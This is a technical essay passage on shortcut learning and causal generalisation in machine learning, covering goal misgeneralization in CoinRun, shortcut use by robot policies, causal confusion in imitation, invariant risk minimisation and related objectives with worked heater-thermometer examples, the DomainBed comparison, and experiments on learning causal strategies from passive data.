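Neural networks can infer variables that nobody recorded and use them for prediction, and the thermometer gap is an example. A network that also receives data on sunscreen could infer that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream have a common cause. If people carry sunscreen on 90 per cent of sunny days and 10 per cent of other days, whatever they wear, the difference between the two towns' ice cream rates shrinks from 32 percentage points to 11 on days with sunscreen and 17 on days without it. A photograph with visible shadows might remove the difference altogether. The argument therefore applies only to the extent that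 the inputs leave the environment uncertain.

The reply to this objection is that a model trained on fixed data, without environment labels or data from interventions, can't determine which hidden variables are the right ones or what values they take. This is too strong as a claim about prediction, because a model can predict well without having the right name for the hidden variable. The argument is much more convincing when the model is used to choose actions, because several causal graphs can fit the same observations, as they did for the heater, but imply different results when somebody intervenes.

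An ice cream seller who followed such a model's predictions might hand out free shorts, which would change P(sun | shorts). Retraining the model on the new sales would restore its accuracy, but the model might learn the new correlation instead of the cause.

### Moving the coin

Video games allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls the environment. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learns by trial and error, and the coin is its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

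The 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but in all of them an agent that learned to "go right" would also "get the coin". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often, and randomising its position in more levels helped further.

Success rates in this test need a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points better than a script that just moved and jumped to the right. The small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

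Changing 2 per cent had a large effect here, whereas randomising 2 per cent of the thermometer readings only lowers their weight from 0.80 to 0.76. This is probably because the coin is a perfect guide to the reward, so an agent that can see it gains little by also knowing that it is usually on the right. The thermometer carries information that the dial lacks, so using it still improves the training objective. A few exceptions can be enough to correct a shortcut that adds little information to the causal feature, although the blond men in CelebA were not enough.

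The variation also doesn't have to cover every later case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Results were less encouraging in a similar maze test, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and varied the size of the area in which it could appear. Larger areas helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

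Varying one feature does not separate the others from each other. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not use location as a shortcut, but colour and shape still always occurred together. When the agent later had to pick between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was not a mistake by the standard of its training, because the reward fitted "find yellow things" just as well as "find lines".

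### A million robot recordings

A large mixture of data can still leave a shortcut in place if its parts have little overlap, as appears to happen with robot data. Robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, often train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings combined from different groups' data sets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three of these policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different parts of the collection, so the policies apparently selected the task based on how the scene looked.

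The collection contains 182,158 distinct tasks, but only 165 of them occur in more than one of its sub-datasets. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, and they differ from one another in background and camera position. The background also varies with the task within some sub-datasets. In one, people moving around the laboratory changed the background at about the same times as the task changed. More recordings of this kind would cover more places but provide no further evidence that the background is irrelevant.

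Xing and colleagues model the problem with two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be a feature that matters to the task, such as the object to pick up, and v one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between them by mutual information, I(u, v), the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that disappear when we learn the other. Since the total uncertainty varies between data sets, they divide by the average of the two entropies:

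normalised information = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose two sub-datasets share no objects or viewpoints, and u and v are independent within each. Xing and colleagues prove that the normalised information is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the normalised information is 1. If each has five objects and five viewpoints, all equally common, C is about 9.3 and the normalised information falls to 0.30. Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation.

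The viewpoint always reveals which of the two sub-datasets a recording came from. That is exactly one bit whether each sub-dataset has five objects or five thousand, so diversity only makes it a smaller share of the information the policy needs. This can still help in practice. If the viewpoint leaves five possible objects, the policy has to use the instruction or the image to choose among them, and it may continue to do so from a new viewpoint. But removing the link between viewpoint and object requires overlap between the sub-datasets.

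Another theorem in the paper gives an upper limit on the normalised information, and this limit falls to zero as the sub-datasets come to share all their objects and viewpoints. The limit is wrong in general because it does not account for how often the shared values occur. For example, suppose both sub-datasets contain a banana and a melon, filmed from the left and from the right. In one, 90 per cent of the recordings show the banana and, independently, 90 per cent are from the left. In the other, both figures are 10 per cent. The limit is zero because all objects and viewpoints are shared. Yet in the pooled data, 82 per cent of the recordings from the left show the banana, and the normalised information is 0.32. Sharing objects and viewpoints removes the correlation between them completely only if either the objects or the viewpoints occur in the same proportions in both sub-datasets.

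In a simulator, Xing and colleagues trained policies to move a bowl to a plate, using two sub-datasets with different starting positions and camera angles. They then tested each set of positions from the other set's angles. All three kinds of policy went from complete failure to at least some success when the researchers widened the range of angles in each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. The researchers chose the angles to find the range where behaviour changes, so the results show that the effect exists but not how large it is in ordinary data.

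In one case, adding more viewpoints to the data did harm. With ten tasks filmed from only two viewpoints, a policy had some success on new combinations of task and viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues gave each task its own viewpoint, making ten in all, success fell to zero. The viewpoint now identified the task completely, whereas before it had revealed only one bit of information about it.

They also tested a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large amounts of robot data, on 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks. One task was to put a tissue bag on a plate, always filmed by the left camera, and the other was to do the same with a snack bag, always filmed by the right camera. They then swapped the cameras for the test. Human judges scored each attempt from 0 (the robot tries to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly does the task that went with that camera in training).

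| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object never appeared in the test, but its demonstrations paired the same instruction with both cameras. If it made up half the demonstrations from each camera, it would have halved the information that the camera gives about the task, from 1 bit to 0.5. Adding these demonstrations was enough to make the shortcut disappear, which resembles the result with the coin. The numbers are rough because each condition had only ten trials. The third object also increased the total number of demonstrations, and no policy in the comparison received the same number of extra demonstrations without the overlap.

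### Edited texts and images

The artificial images in the last row of the table come from interventions on existing data. Researchers change a feature and keep the label, which is less expensive than collecting new data. They can choose the changes to balance the data exactly, which random replacement cannot do.

Suppose Eisenstein's restaurant reviews cover pizza and sushi in equal numbers, and 80 per cent of the pizza reviews and 20 per cent of the sushi reviews are positive. Adding a copy of every review with the food chosen at random lowers the positive share of pizza reviews only to 65 per cent, because the random choice often leaves the food unchanged. Swapping the food in every copy lowers the share to exactly 50 per cent, because each copy pairs the original's sentiment with the other food.

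This kind of editing works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. An editor can avoid that limit by changing the core feature instead, for example by replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" and reversing the label. Every unchanged word then appears equally often with both labels, including words that nobody suspected. The drawback is that this also happens to relevant words the editor leaves unchanged. If the review also contains "I'll be back tomorrow", changing only the adjective produces a muddled review and teaches the model that planning to return is unrelated to whether the customer enjoyed the meal.

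Editing images is harder. Xing and colleagues used software to cut the target object out of each picture, fill in the background and paste in a different object, then put the original object back elsewhere as a distraction. This reduced reliance on the shortcut in simulation and on the real robot. In simulation, they measured only whether the robot went for the wrong object, not whether it completed the task, because precise cutting and filling was too difficult across the different scenes. They have not tried the method on anything as large as Open X-Embodiment.

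Edits can also leave traces. If a network can distinguish edited pictures from untouched ones, it can ignore the viewpoint in the edited pictures and keep using it in the rest, much as a flexible predictor uses the thermometer only when the gap is small. Real pictures are untouched, so the shortcut would return when the robot was deployed. The traces can affect a network even if people can't see them. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) found that their game-playing model behaved differently in training and in use partly because two pieces of software resized the images slightly differently, though the results looked identical to a human. This doesn't show that networks exploit such traces to keep a shortcut, and the robot's improvement with artificial viewpoints suggests that they don't always do so.

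### Larger models and more data

Training a large enough model on enough data might remove the shortcut. The argument is that, as the data grows, storing a separate link for every place where shorts and ice cream go together would take more capacity than storing the single fact that sunny weather leads to both. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger image networks sometimes relied more on the spurious feature.

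Yue and colleagues present the best recent evidence in favour of scale. They trained models to play video games by imitating more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. Imitation is a hard case because the model's actions affect what it sees next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an imitator that learns to brake when the brake light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so it matches the human driver's behaviour almost perfectly, but an imitator that relies on it will never begin to brake. De Haan and colleagues found that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, and they proposed identifying the right causes by acting in the environment or asking the expert.

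Yue and colleagues built a toy version. The inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. The right policy is to brake if and only if there is an obstacle. All the neural networks with at least one hidden layer approached this policy, and deeper ones did so faster. A linear model made no progress. This is odd because a linear rule solves the task and is normally easy to fit, so the failure may have more to do with the training settings than with causality.

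The toy problem is a favourable case for scale because the causal policy is also the most accurate one on the training data. If obstacles and clear stretches each last ten frames, the brake light matches the right action in 90 per cent of frames, while the presence of an obstacle matches it in all of them. A network that fits the data well enough must therefore use the obstacle.

Now suppose that fog makes the obstacle detector wrong in 20 per cent of frames, while the human driver still sees perfectly. The brake light now predicts the driver's braking better than the detector does. When the detector first reports an obstacle and the light is off, the most accurate prediction from the training data is only a 31 per cent probability that the driver brakes. More data and a deeper network would bring the model closer to that figure, even though braking that rarely would be wrong on the road.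 Scale therefore doesn't remove a shortcut that the training objective rewards, although it helps when the shortcut comes from poor learning.

For the full-sized models, which had 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, nobody could say what the causally correct action was in every frame, so Yue and colleagues used a narrower measure. They replaced some video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and calculated how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means that the model is using the video instead of repeating its last action. This score rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set of about 30 million frames.

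Copying past actions is a real failure in imitation, so the result is useful. But a model that watched the brake light would score as well as one that watched the road, because the score doesn't measure whether a model attends to the right part of the screen. The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit, and Yue and colleagues accept that reliance on the images and good generalisation do not always go together. Results in the games were mixed. The largest model was clearly the best in a shooting game, but in a hovercraft race the four models took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds, from smallest to largest.

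When a hidden variable influences both the expert's actions and what the imitator sees, the situation is closer to the foggy road. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compared ordinary imitation methods, which use every observation, with versions that use the causal structure to choose which observations to condition on. When the distribution of the hidden variable changed after training, the success of every ordinary method fell to nearly zero. The causal versions kept much more of their performance, although one of them also failed completely in the hardest mazes.

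Longer reasoning is another form of scale. *CausalGame* (2026) tested language models in games with hidden confounders, selection bias and faulty measurements, where a player using the best possible strategy survives about 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 survived 66.8 per cent of the time with its standard reasoning budget, 67.8 per cent with a high one and 65.4 per cent with the highest. These small differences may be chance, and they give no sign that longer reasoning closes the gap with the best strategy. Some agents survived often but scored zero on understanding the hidden mechanism, so they had apparently found a workable strategy by trial and error.

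## How much do environment labels help?

Environment labels let a training method detect that a feature's link to the target varies across environments. The method could then remove a shortcut that would survive in pooled data, though in theory this takes many environments that differ in the right ways. On standard image benchmarks, methods that used environment labels did little better than well-tuned ordinary training.

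### Three objectives

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a representation that turns the input into features and a classifier that turns the features into a prediction. It requires a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and among those it looks for the one with the lowest total loss. A representation that contains both the dial and the thermometer fails this condition, because the best weight on the thermometer is 0.8 in some homes and 0.2 in others.

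Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, which minimises the sum over environments of

R(f) + λ · (slope of R(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

where R is the average loss in one environment, f is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the model pays a penalty. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

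Krueger and colleagues proposed an alternative called risk extrapolation in 2020. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes it as penalising the variance of the losses across environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss of any group.

IRM and risk extrapolation require a label for each example's environment, but nobody has to identify the shortcut. Group DRO can also use environments as its groups. On Waterbirds, however, the groups depend on the background, so somebody has to identify the shortcut and label it in every picture. The group labels on CelebA also encode the shortcut, so the large gain from them is poor evidence for the value of environment labels alone.

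### Two kinds of home

Suppose half the homes have good thermometers (s² = 0.25), half have poor ones (s² = 4), and we know which are which. The rule a·X1 + b·X2 has an expected squared error of

R = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²s²

and the slope in the IRM penalty is

−2·[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) − b²s²]

In both expressions, s² appears only in the term b²s², so b must be 0 for the two slopes to both be zero or for the two losses to be equal. Once the thermometer's weight is zero, a = 1 gives the lowest loss. Both methods therefore find the causal rule if they enforce their constraints exactly.

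Group DRO doesn't. The loss is always larger in the homes with poor thermometers unless b = 0, so group DRO picks the best rule for those homes:

| Objective | Weights (X1, X2) | Error at s² = 0.25 | Error at s² = 4 | Error at s² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 2.51 |
| Group DRO | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| IRM or risk extrapolation, constraint exact | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

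Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the loss in the worst environment amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training environments' losses. This protects against mixtures of the training environments, but not against more extreme environments. The causal rule performs worst of the three rules in both kinds of training home, so it helps only if later homes have much worse thermometers.

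In practice, λ is finite, so the thermometer keeps some weight. When b is small, using the thermometer reduces the loss in proportion to b, but the penalty that remains after the dial's weight adjusts is proportional to b⁴. With λ = 100 the best b is about 0.065, and with λ = 10,000 it is still about 0.015.

Risk extrapolation also needs the label to be equally noisy in every environment. Suppose the homes with good thermometers leave their windows open, which raises the variance of N from 1 to 3. The causal rule now has an error of 3 in those homes and 1 in the others, so risk extrapolation penalises it. Among the rules with equal loss in both kinds of home, the one with the lowest loss gives the thermometer a weight of 0.42, not much less than the 0.48 from ordinary training. IRM still finds the causal rule, because X1 alone has the same best coefficient in both kinds of home.

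### Too few environments

In a variant of this example, every home has two thermometers. In half the homes, the first has a noise variance of 0.25 and the second has 4, and in the other half these are reversed. Each thermometer's noise therefore differs between the halves, but the average of the two readings has a noise variance of 1.06 in both. A rule with a weight of 0.52 on the dial and 0.48 on the average has an error of 0.52 in both halves, so neither IRM nor risk extrapolation penalises it. Both methods select this rule over the dial alone, which has an error of 1.00. Ordinary training on the pooled data would find the same rule, and its error rises to 2.62 in a home where both thermometers have a noise variance of 20.

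A third set of homes where both thermometers are poor would close this loophole. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for classification. In their model, the label has the same frequency in every environment, the invariant and spurious features are Gaussian with means that depend on the label, and the input is a linear mixture of these features. They assume unlimited data from each environment. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and the environments aren't degenerate, every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the spurious features. If the number of environments is at most the number of spurious dimensions, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a strictly lower loss than the best invariant predictor. If the spurious signal is strong enough,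 such a solution can use only spurious features.

A photograph has many possible spurious features, such as lighting, background, camera and season, but most data sets have only a few labelled environments. The theorem therefore suggests that IRM's exact condition will often be too weak for images.

An earlier guarantee for linear regression, from Arjovsky and colleagues, requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied directions. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, roughly how many independent features it keeps. With 20 inputs and 10 features kept, the guarantee needs more than 12 environments. Yet in their simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training did. A likely reason is that a single number controlled how the noise changed between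 environments, so the spurious features couldn't offset one another as the two thermometers do.

Having many environments also doesn't help if the shortcut holds in all of them. If homes differ only in how much people turn the dial, the same rule is best in every home, and all three objectives keep the shortcut. Splitting one data set at random into a hundred "environments" is useless for the same reason.

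### Shortcuts that pass the test

The practical IRM penalty measures only whether rescaling the model's output would reduce its loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this penalty can miss a shortcut even with unlimited data.

A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with the label coded as +1 or −1. In the failing case, the digit bit differs from the label in 10 per cent of examples in every environment. The colour bit differs from the label in 20 per cent of examples in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

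| Method | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM that checks only rescaling | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

When both bits point to +1, the third model predicts 0.96. The true average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the model is slightly overconfident. When only the digit points to +1, the model predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so it is underconfident. The penalty measures whether the output as a whole is too large or too small, so these two errors cancel out. A check that treated the two cases separately would have shown that the relation between output and label differs between the environments.

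All three models make the same yes-or-no predictions here because the digit is the stronger signal, so the extra loss comes from misplaced confidence. On the version of the problem with the original Colored MNIST settings, where colour is the stronger signal, training with the practical penalty does find the right rule. Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is fragile with finite samples, since a truly invariant relation never looks exactly invariant in a sample.

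Nonlinear models have another way to pass the test. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features when an input resembles the training environments, and uses every feature otherwise. With 100 spurious dimensions and a moderate boundary around the training environments, the model uses every feature on fewer than about 4 in a million training examples, so the penalty is tiny. In a new environment far from all the training ones, it uses every feature on nearly every input and behaves like a model that had ordinary training. If the new environment also reverses a strong enough spurious correlation, the model gets almost everything wrong. This last result assumes that the spurious part of the ordinary classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment.

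The theorem holds for almost any way of turning the underlying features into an input, as long as the features can in principle be recovered from it. But it proves only that such a model exists and scores well, not that gradient descent would find a model with such a contrived boundary. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the model recognise and memorise them. The theorem is better read as showing that a low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance than as predicting what trained networks do.

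### Matching features across environments

Another family of methods uses environment labels to make the distribution of the features themselves the same in every environment. In the heater example, this can remove the wrong feature. If people in one town turn the dial more, the dial's distribution differs between towns, so the method may discard it.

Some methods match the distribution of features across environments separately for each class. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example where this fails. The label is positive when a hidden quantity c is at least 0. The model's inputs are c plus an offset, and the offset itself, which is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The distribution of c differs between the two environments in a way that cancels the offset, so "c plus offset" has the same distribution within each class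 in both. A cut-off at 1.5 on this feature gives 100 per cent accuracy in training, but accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent in a new environment with an offset of 0. Subtracting the offset would have given 100 per cent in all three environments.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested neural networks on a version of a dataset by Shah and colleagues in which a simple feature is spurious and a more complex one is stable. Ordinary training reached 57.6 per cent accuracy in the new environment, and six feature-matching methods reached between 53.0 and 64.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent when the training method used labels showing which examples from different environments had the same value of the stable feature. Those labels are far more informative than the name of the environment. They also prove that, in their general model, more than one choice of causal features can fit the data equally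 well, even when the data include interventions on the environment and a record of which images show the same object.

A representation can also be invariant because it leaves something out. Suppose the outdoor temperature affects the room but has the same distribution in every training town. A model that uses only the dial is then invariant across those towns, but it will be wrong in a colder one. Salaudeen and Koyejo try to prevent this by training two representations in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022). One must satisfy IRM's condition, and the other can hold information specific to each environment. Together they must predict as well as the full input, and they must be independent of each other among examples with the same label. The dial and the thermometer meet this independence condition in the heater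 example, because the thermometer depends on the dial only through the room temperature, which is the label.

Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that the conditions together recover all the causes if the spurious features are effects of the label and the mechanisms stay fixed. They note that the method can confuse the two representations if the effects also predict the label in the same way in every environment, as the standard-model thermometer does.

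### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had claimed that dozens of methods improve accuracy in new environments, but they had tested them with different networks, data sets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions in a test suite called DomainBed. The nine included ordinary training, IRM, group DRO and several methods that match features.

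The suite had seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST have artificial environments. The others include PACS, whose environments include photographs and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from camera traps. The researchers hid one environment, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one, then repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random settings of each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

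The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments, in per cent, under three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine | Ordinary, Colored MNIST only | IRM, Colored MNIST only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
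| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the hidden environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on the four data sets where they made that comparison, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 per cent on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation explain this. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures, and is itself an intervention that removes some features.

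Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that the special methods are useless, and the other methods might also improve with better technique. Most of the data sets were also poor tests of shortcuts. They note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment affects how the images look but probably carries little information about their labels. A method designed to ignore an unstable link between a feature and the label has little to gain where no such link exists. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that environment labels add little on ordinary image shifts, but weak evidence about whether they help when a shortcut reverses.

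The result also dates from 2020 and comes from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 network on the five natural-image data sets. Its ranking may not carry over to today's much larger pretrained models, which may already have learned the core feature before any training with environment labels.

### Choosing a model without test data

In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM was nearly 12 percentage points better than ordinary training when the researchers could check their settings on the hidden environment. The advantage disappeared when they chose settings by accuracy in the training environments. IRM could produce a good model, but the researchers couldn't use that accuracy to identify which setting had produced it.

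The heater example has the same problem. Somebody who chooses λ by testing on fresh data from the two kinds of training home will set it to zero, because the average error there is 0.68 for the pooled rule and 1.00 for the causal rule. Any selection based on data from the training environments favours the shortcut, even if the training objective penalised it.

Leaving out one training environment at a time imitates the real task better. In the heater example, it exposes the shortcut, because a rule fitted to the good thermometers does badly on the poor ones. But with only two training environments, leaving one out leaves IRM with nothing to compare during selection. This was the case on Colored MNIST, which may explain why the results in the second row of the table are so poor there. The approach also assumes that the new environment differs from the old ones about as much as they differ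 from each other.

Choosing settings using data from the hidden environment isn't a legitimate alternative, because a real user has no labelled data from it, or could train on that data if they had any. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since every such rule contains an assumption about how new environments will differ. Salaudeen and Koyejo report that they select better models by measuring whether the two representations in their method are independent given the label than by using the usual validation accuracy. This measure uses no test data, but it is only as reliable as the causal graph it is based on.

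### Auditing a finished model

Environment labels might also help after training. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) propose a score for each input feature of a trained model. They replace the feature's value with one drawn from a reference environment and measure how much the model's output changes on average. They repeat this in every other environment, then divide the variance of the results by their squared mean. A score of zero means the model is equally sensitive to the replacement everywhere, which they take as a sign of a causal feature.

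They prove that the score separates causal from spurious features exactly in a linear model if several conditions hold:

- there are at least three environments
- the averages of the spurious features shift between environments, and not all by the same distance from the reference
- the causal features have the same distribution everywhere
- the model gives each feature some weight.

The condition on causal features is hard to meet, because if people in some homes turn the dial more, the dial gets a positive score and looks spurious. The method and IRM also fail in different cases. With shifts of 1, −1 and 0, IRM detects the spurious feature, but the score misses it if the third environment is the reference, because the other two are equally far from the reference. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, in theory the score detects the feature and IRM doesn't.

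The feature's weight cancels out of the score for a linear model, so all linear models that give the feature a nonzero weight get the same score. That score depends only on how the feature's distribution changes between environments. The method therefore tests the data more than what a particular model has learned.

The results on real data are weak. On bike rentals, the best versions reached a precision of 0.75 when they picked the seven features most likely to be causal. But Vlontzos and colleagues count eight of the 12 features as causal, so random picks would average 0.67. Temperature is one of the eight, even though it varied by 6 to 9 °C between environments, contrary to the method's condition. On wine quality, precision was 0.50 to 0.57, and random picks would average 0.55.

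### Several environments in one context

A model can also receive data from several environments as input, without environment labels. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict missing labels in a table from the labelled rows, without changing its weights for each new table. They pretrained it on synthetic tables, half of which mixed rows from up to four environments. They made these environments by shifting the distribution of one simulated causal process or intervening on variables other than the label.

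The method ranked first on average on all 11 benchmark collections. When Li and colleagues ranked versions of their model against four others on one collection, adding the mixed tables improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17. Mixing environments within a table also worked better than giving each table a single environment, so the benefit didn't come only from more varied pretraining data.

These are ordinary prediction benchmarks, so they don't test what happens when a shortcut reverses. The pretraining task also doesn't clearly reward dropping shortcuts, because the rows to be predicted come from the same mix of environments as the labelled rows. In a table with good and poor thermometers, the best strategy is to use the readings to judge how reliable they are, as the flexible predictor did with pooled data. Pretraining would reward invariance more directly if the rows to be predicted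 came from an environment missing from the labelled rows.

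## Can a model learn causes from experiments it only watches or reads about?

A model can learn from records of other people's experiments how to find causes, if the records show what the experimenter changed and the model can run its own experiments on a new system. Imitating an expert fails when the model copies something that merely accompanies the expert's actions, or when the expert knew something the model doesn't.

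Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive data from observational data in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Data are passive if the learner had no part in collecting them, and observational if nobody intervened on the system. Suppose a student reads that somebody forced a room to 3 degrees above normal, and that the thermometer moved but the heater's dial didn't. The student has learned passively, but from an intervention, and can rule out the same causal graphs as the person who did the experiment. Training text for language models contains many such records, in scientific articles and in programmers' accounts of debugging.

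This qualifies a well-known argument by Judea Pearl, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that a system can learn only associations if all it does is optimise some property of observed data, whatever the property. That limit applies to data in which nobody intervened.

### Imitating an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea with simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with new link strengths and noise levels. The agent began with five experimental steps, in each of which it could set one variable to 4 or −4, and it received the values of all five variables before and after. It then got a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose the intervention to achieve it.

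The agent learned only by imitating an expert program. The program set each variable once, to 4 or −4 at random, starting with a random variable, and then used the results to pick the best action for the goal. In all 1,277 graph structures possible in training, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. An agent that had memorised which variables affect E would therefore never have chosen D.

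Imitation could work here because the routine of setting every variable once is the same in every graph, which makes it easy to copy. An agent that carries out this routine on a new graph then has the information it needs. It must still use the results correctly when they differ from anything in training.

The agent came close to the best possible reward on the test graphs. But simpler rules can also earn a good reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them:

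- repeat the experiment that gave the highest value of E
- repeat the experiment that changed E the most, with the opposite sign if E fell
- set the variable with the steepest regression slope for predicting E on its own
- do the same, but with a regression that controls for the other variables.

The rule about the largest change can fail even without noise. Suppose D raises E by 1.5 per unit and B raises it by 0.8 per unit. D is at 2 when the agent sets it to 4, so E rises by 3. B is at 0 when the agent sets it to −4, so E falls by 3.2. An agent following the rule picks B, but at 4, B contributes only 3.2 to E and D contributes 6. To choose correctly, the agent has to consider how far each variable moved as well as how much E changed.

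The agent matched the expert's choices significantly more closely than it matched any of the four rules. The gap was smaller in fully linear graphs, where the rules often lead to the same choices as the expert's.

In one follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and testing. Some agents started on the goal immediately, and others first watched the system run without intervening. The agents that watched did better, but both groups did much worse than agents that could intervene. Those that could intervene had therefore learned from their training data a method for finding causes in a new system, and the method doesn't work without experiments.

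The agent did worse when its training graphs were less varied. With 428 possible structures instead of 1,277, it still had some success on the test graphs, but less. With 195, it did poorly and got worse as it overfitted. These figures don't isolate the effect of variety, because Lampinen and colleagues reduced the number of structures by forbidding more kinds of influence. Five variables have 20 ordered pairs in which one could affect the other. The original training graphs left out one of these pairs, the 428 structures left out four, and the 195 left out eight. The agent therefore had fewer structures to learn from and more kinds of influence that it never saw in training.

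Other changes reduced performance less. Agents trained on linear graphs still earned over 75 per cent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to set each of those once and leave the rest alone, even for combinations of variables absent from training.

All of these systems are small and have no feedback loops. The agent also had a flawless expert to copy and unlimited demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

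### A language model plays the experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 that was trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant.

The test was a guessing game in which one of three properties (colour, shape or texture) was secretly the correct one. The player started with three identical objects, changed one property of one object, and chose that object. The choice earned a reward if the changed property was the correct one. After three such experiments, the player got three new objects, one with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture, and had to choose the one that was unique in the correct property.

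The prompt contained four complete games in which the right property was always one of the same two. In the test game, it was the third. The player in the examples always tried colour, shape and texture in that order. If the right property in the examples was always colour or shape, for instance, the model had seen experiments on texture, but all of them had failed. In the test game, it had to act on a successful texture experiment, which it had never seen.

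Chinchilla could do this if the examples included explanations of each result or written-out reasoning before the final choice, and did so most reliably with both. With neither, it had some success with the two familiar properties but didn't generalise to the third. With both, it scored far above chance (25 per cent) even when the final choice included an unexpected fourth object. Explanations can also show a learner which feature matters when the data alone can't.

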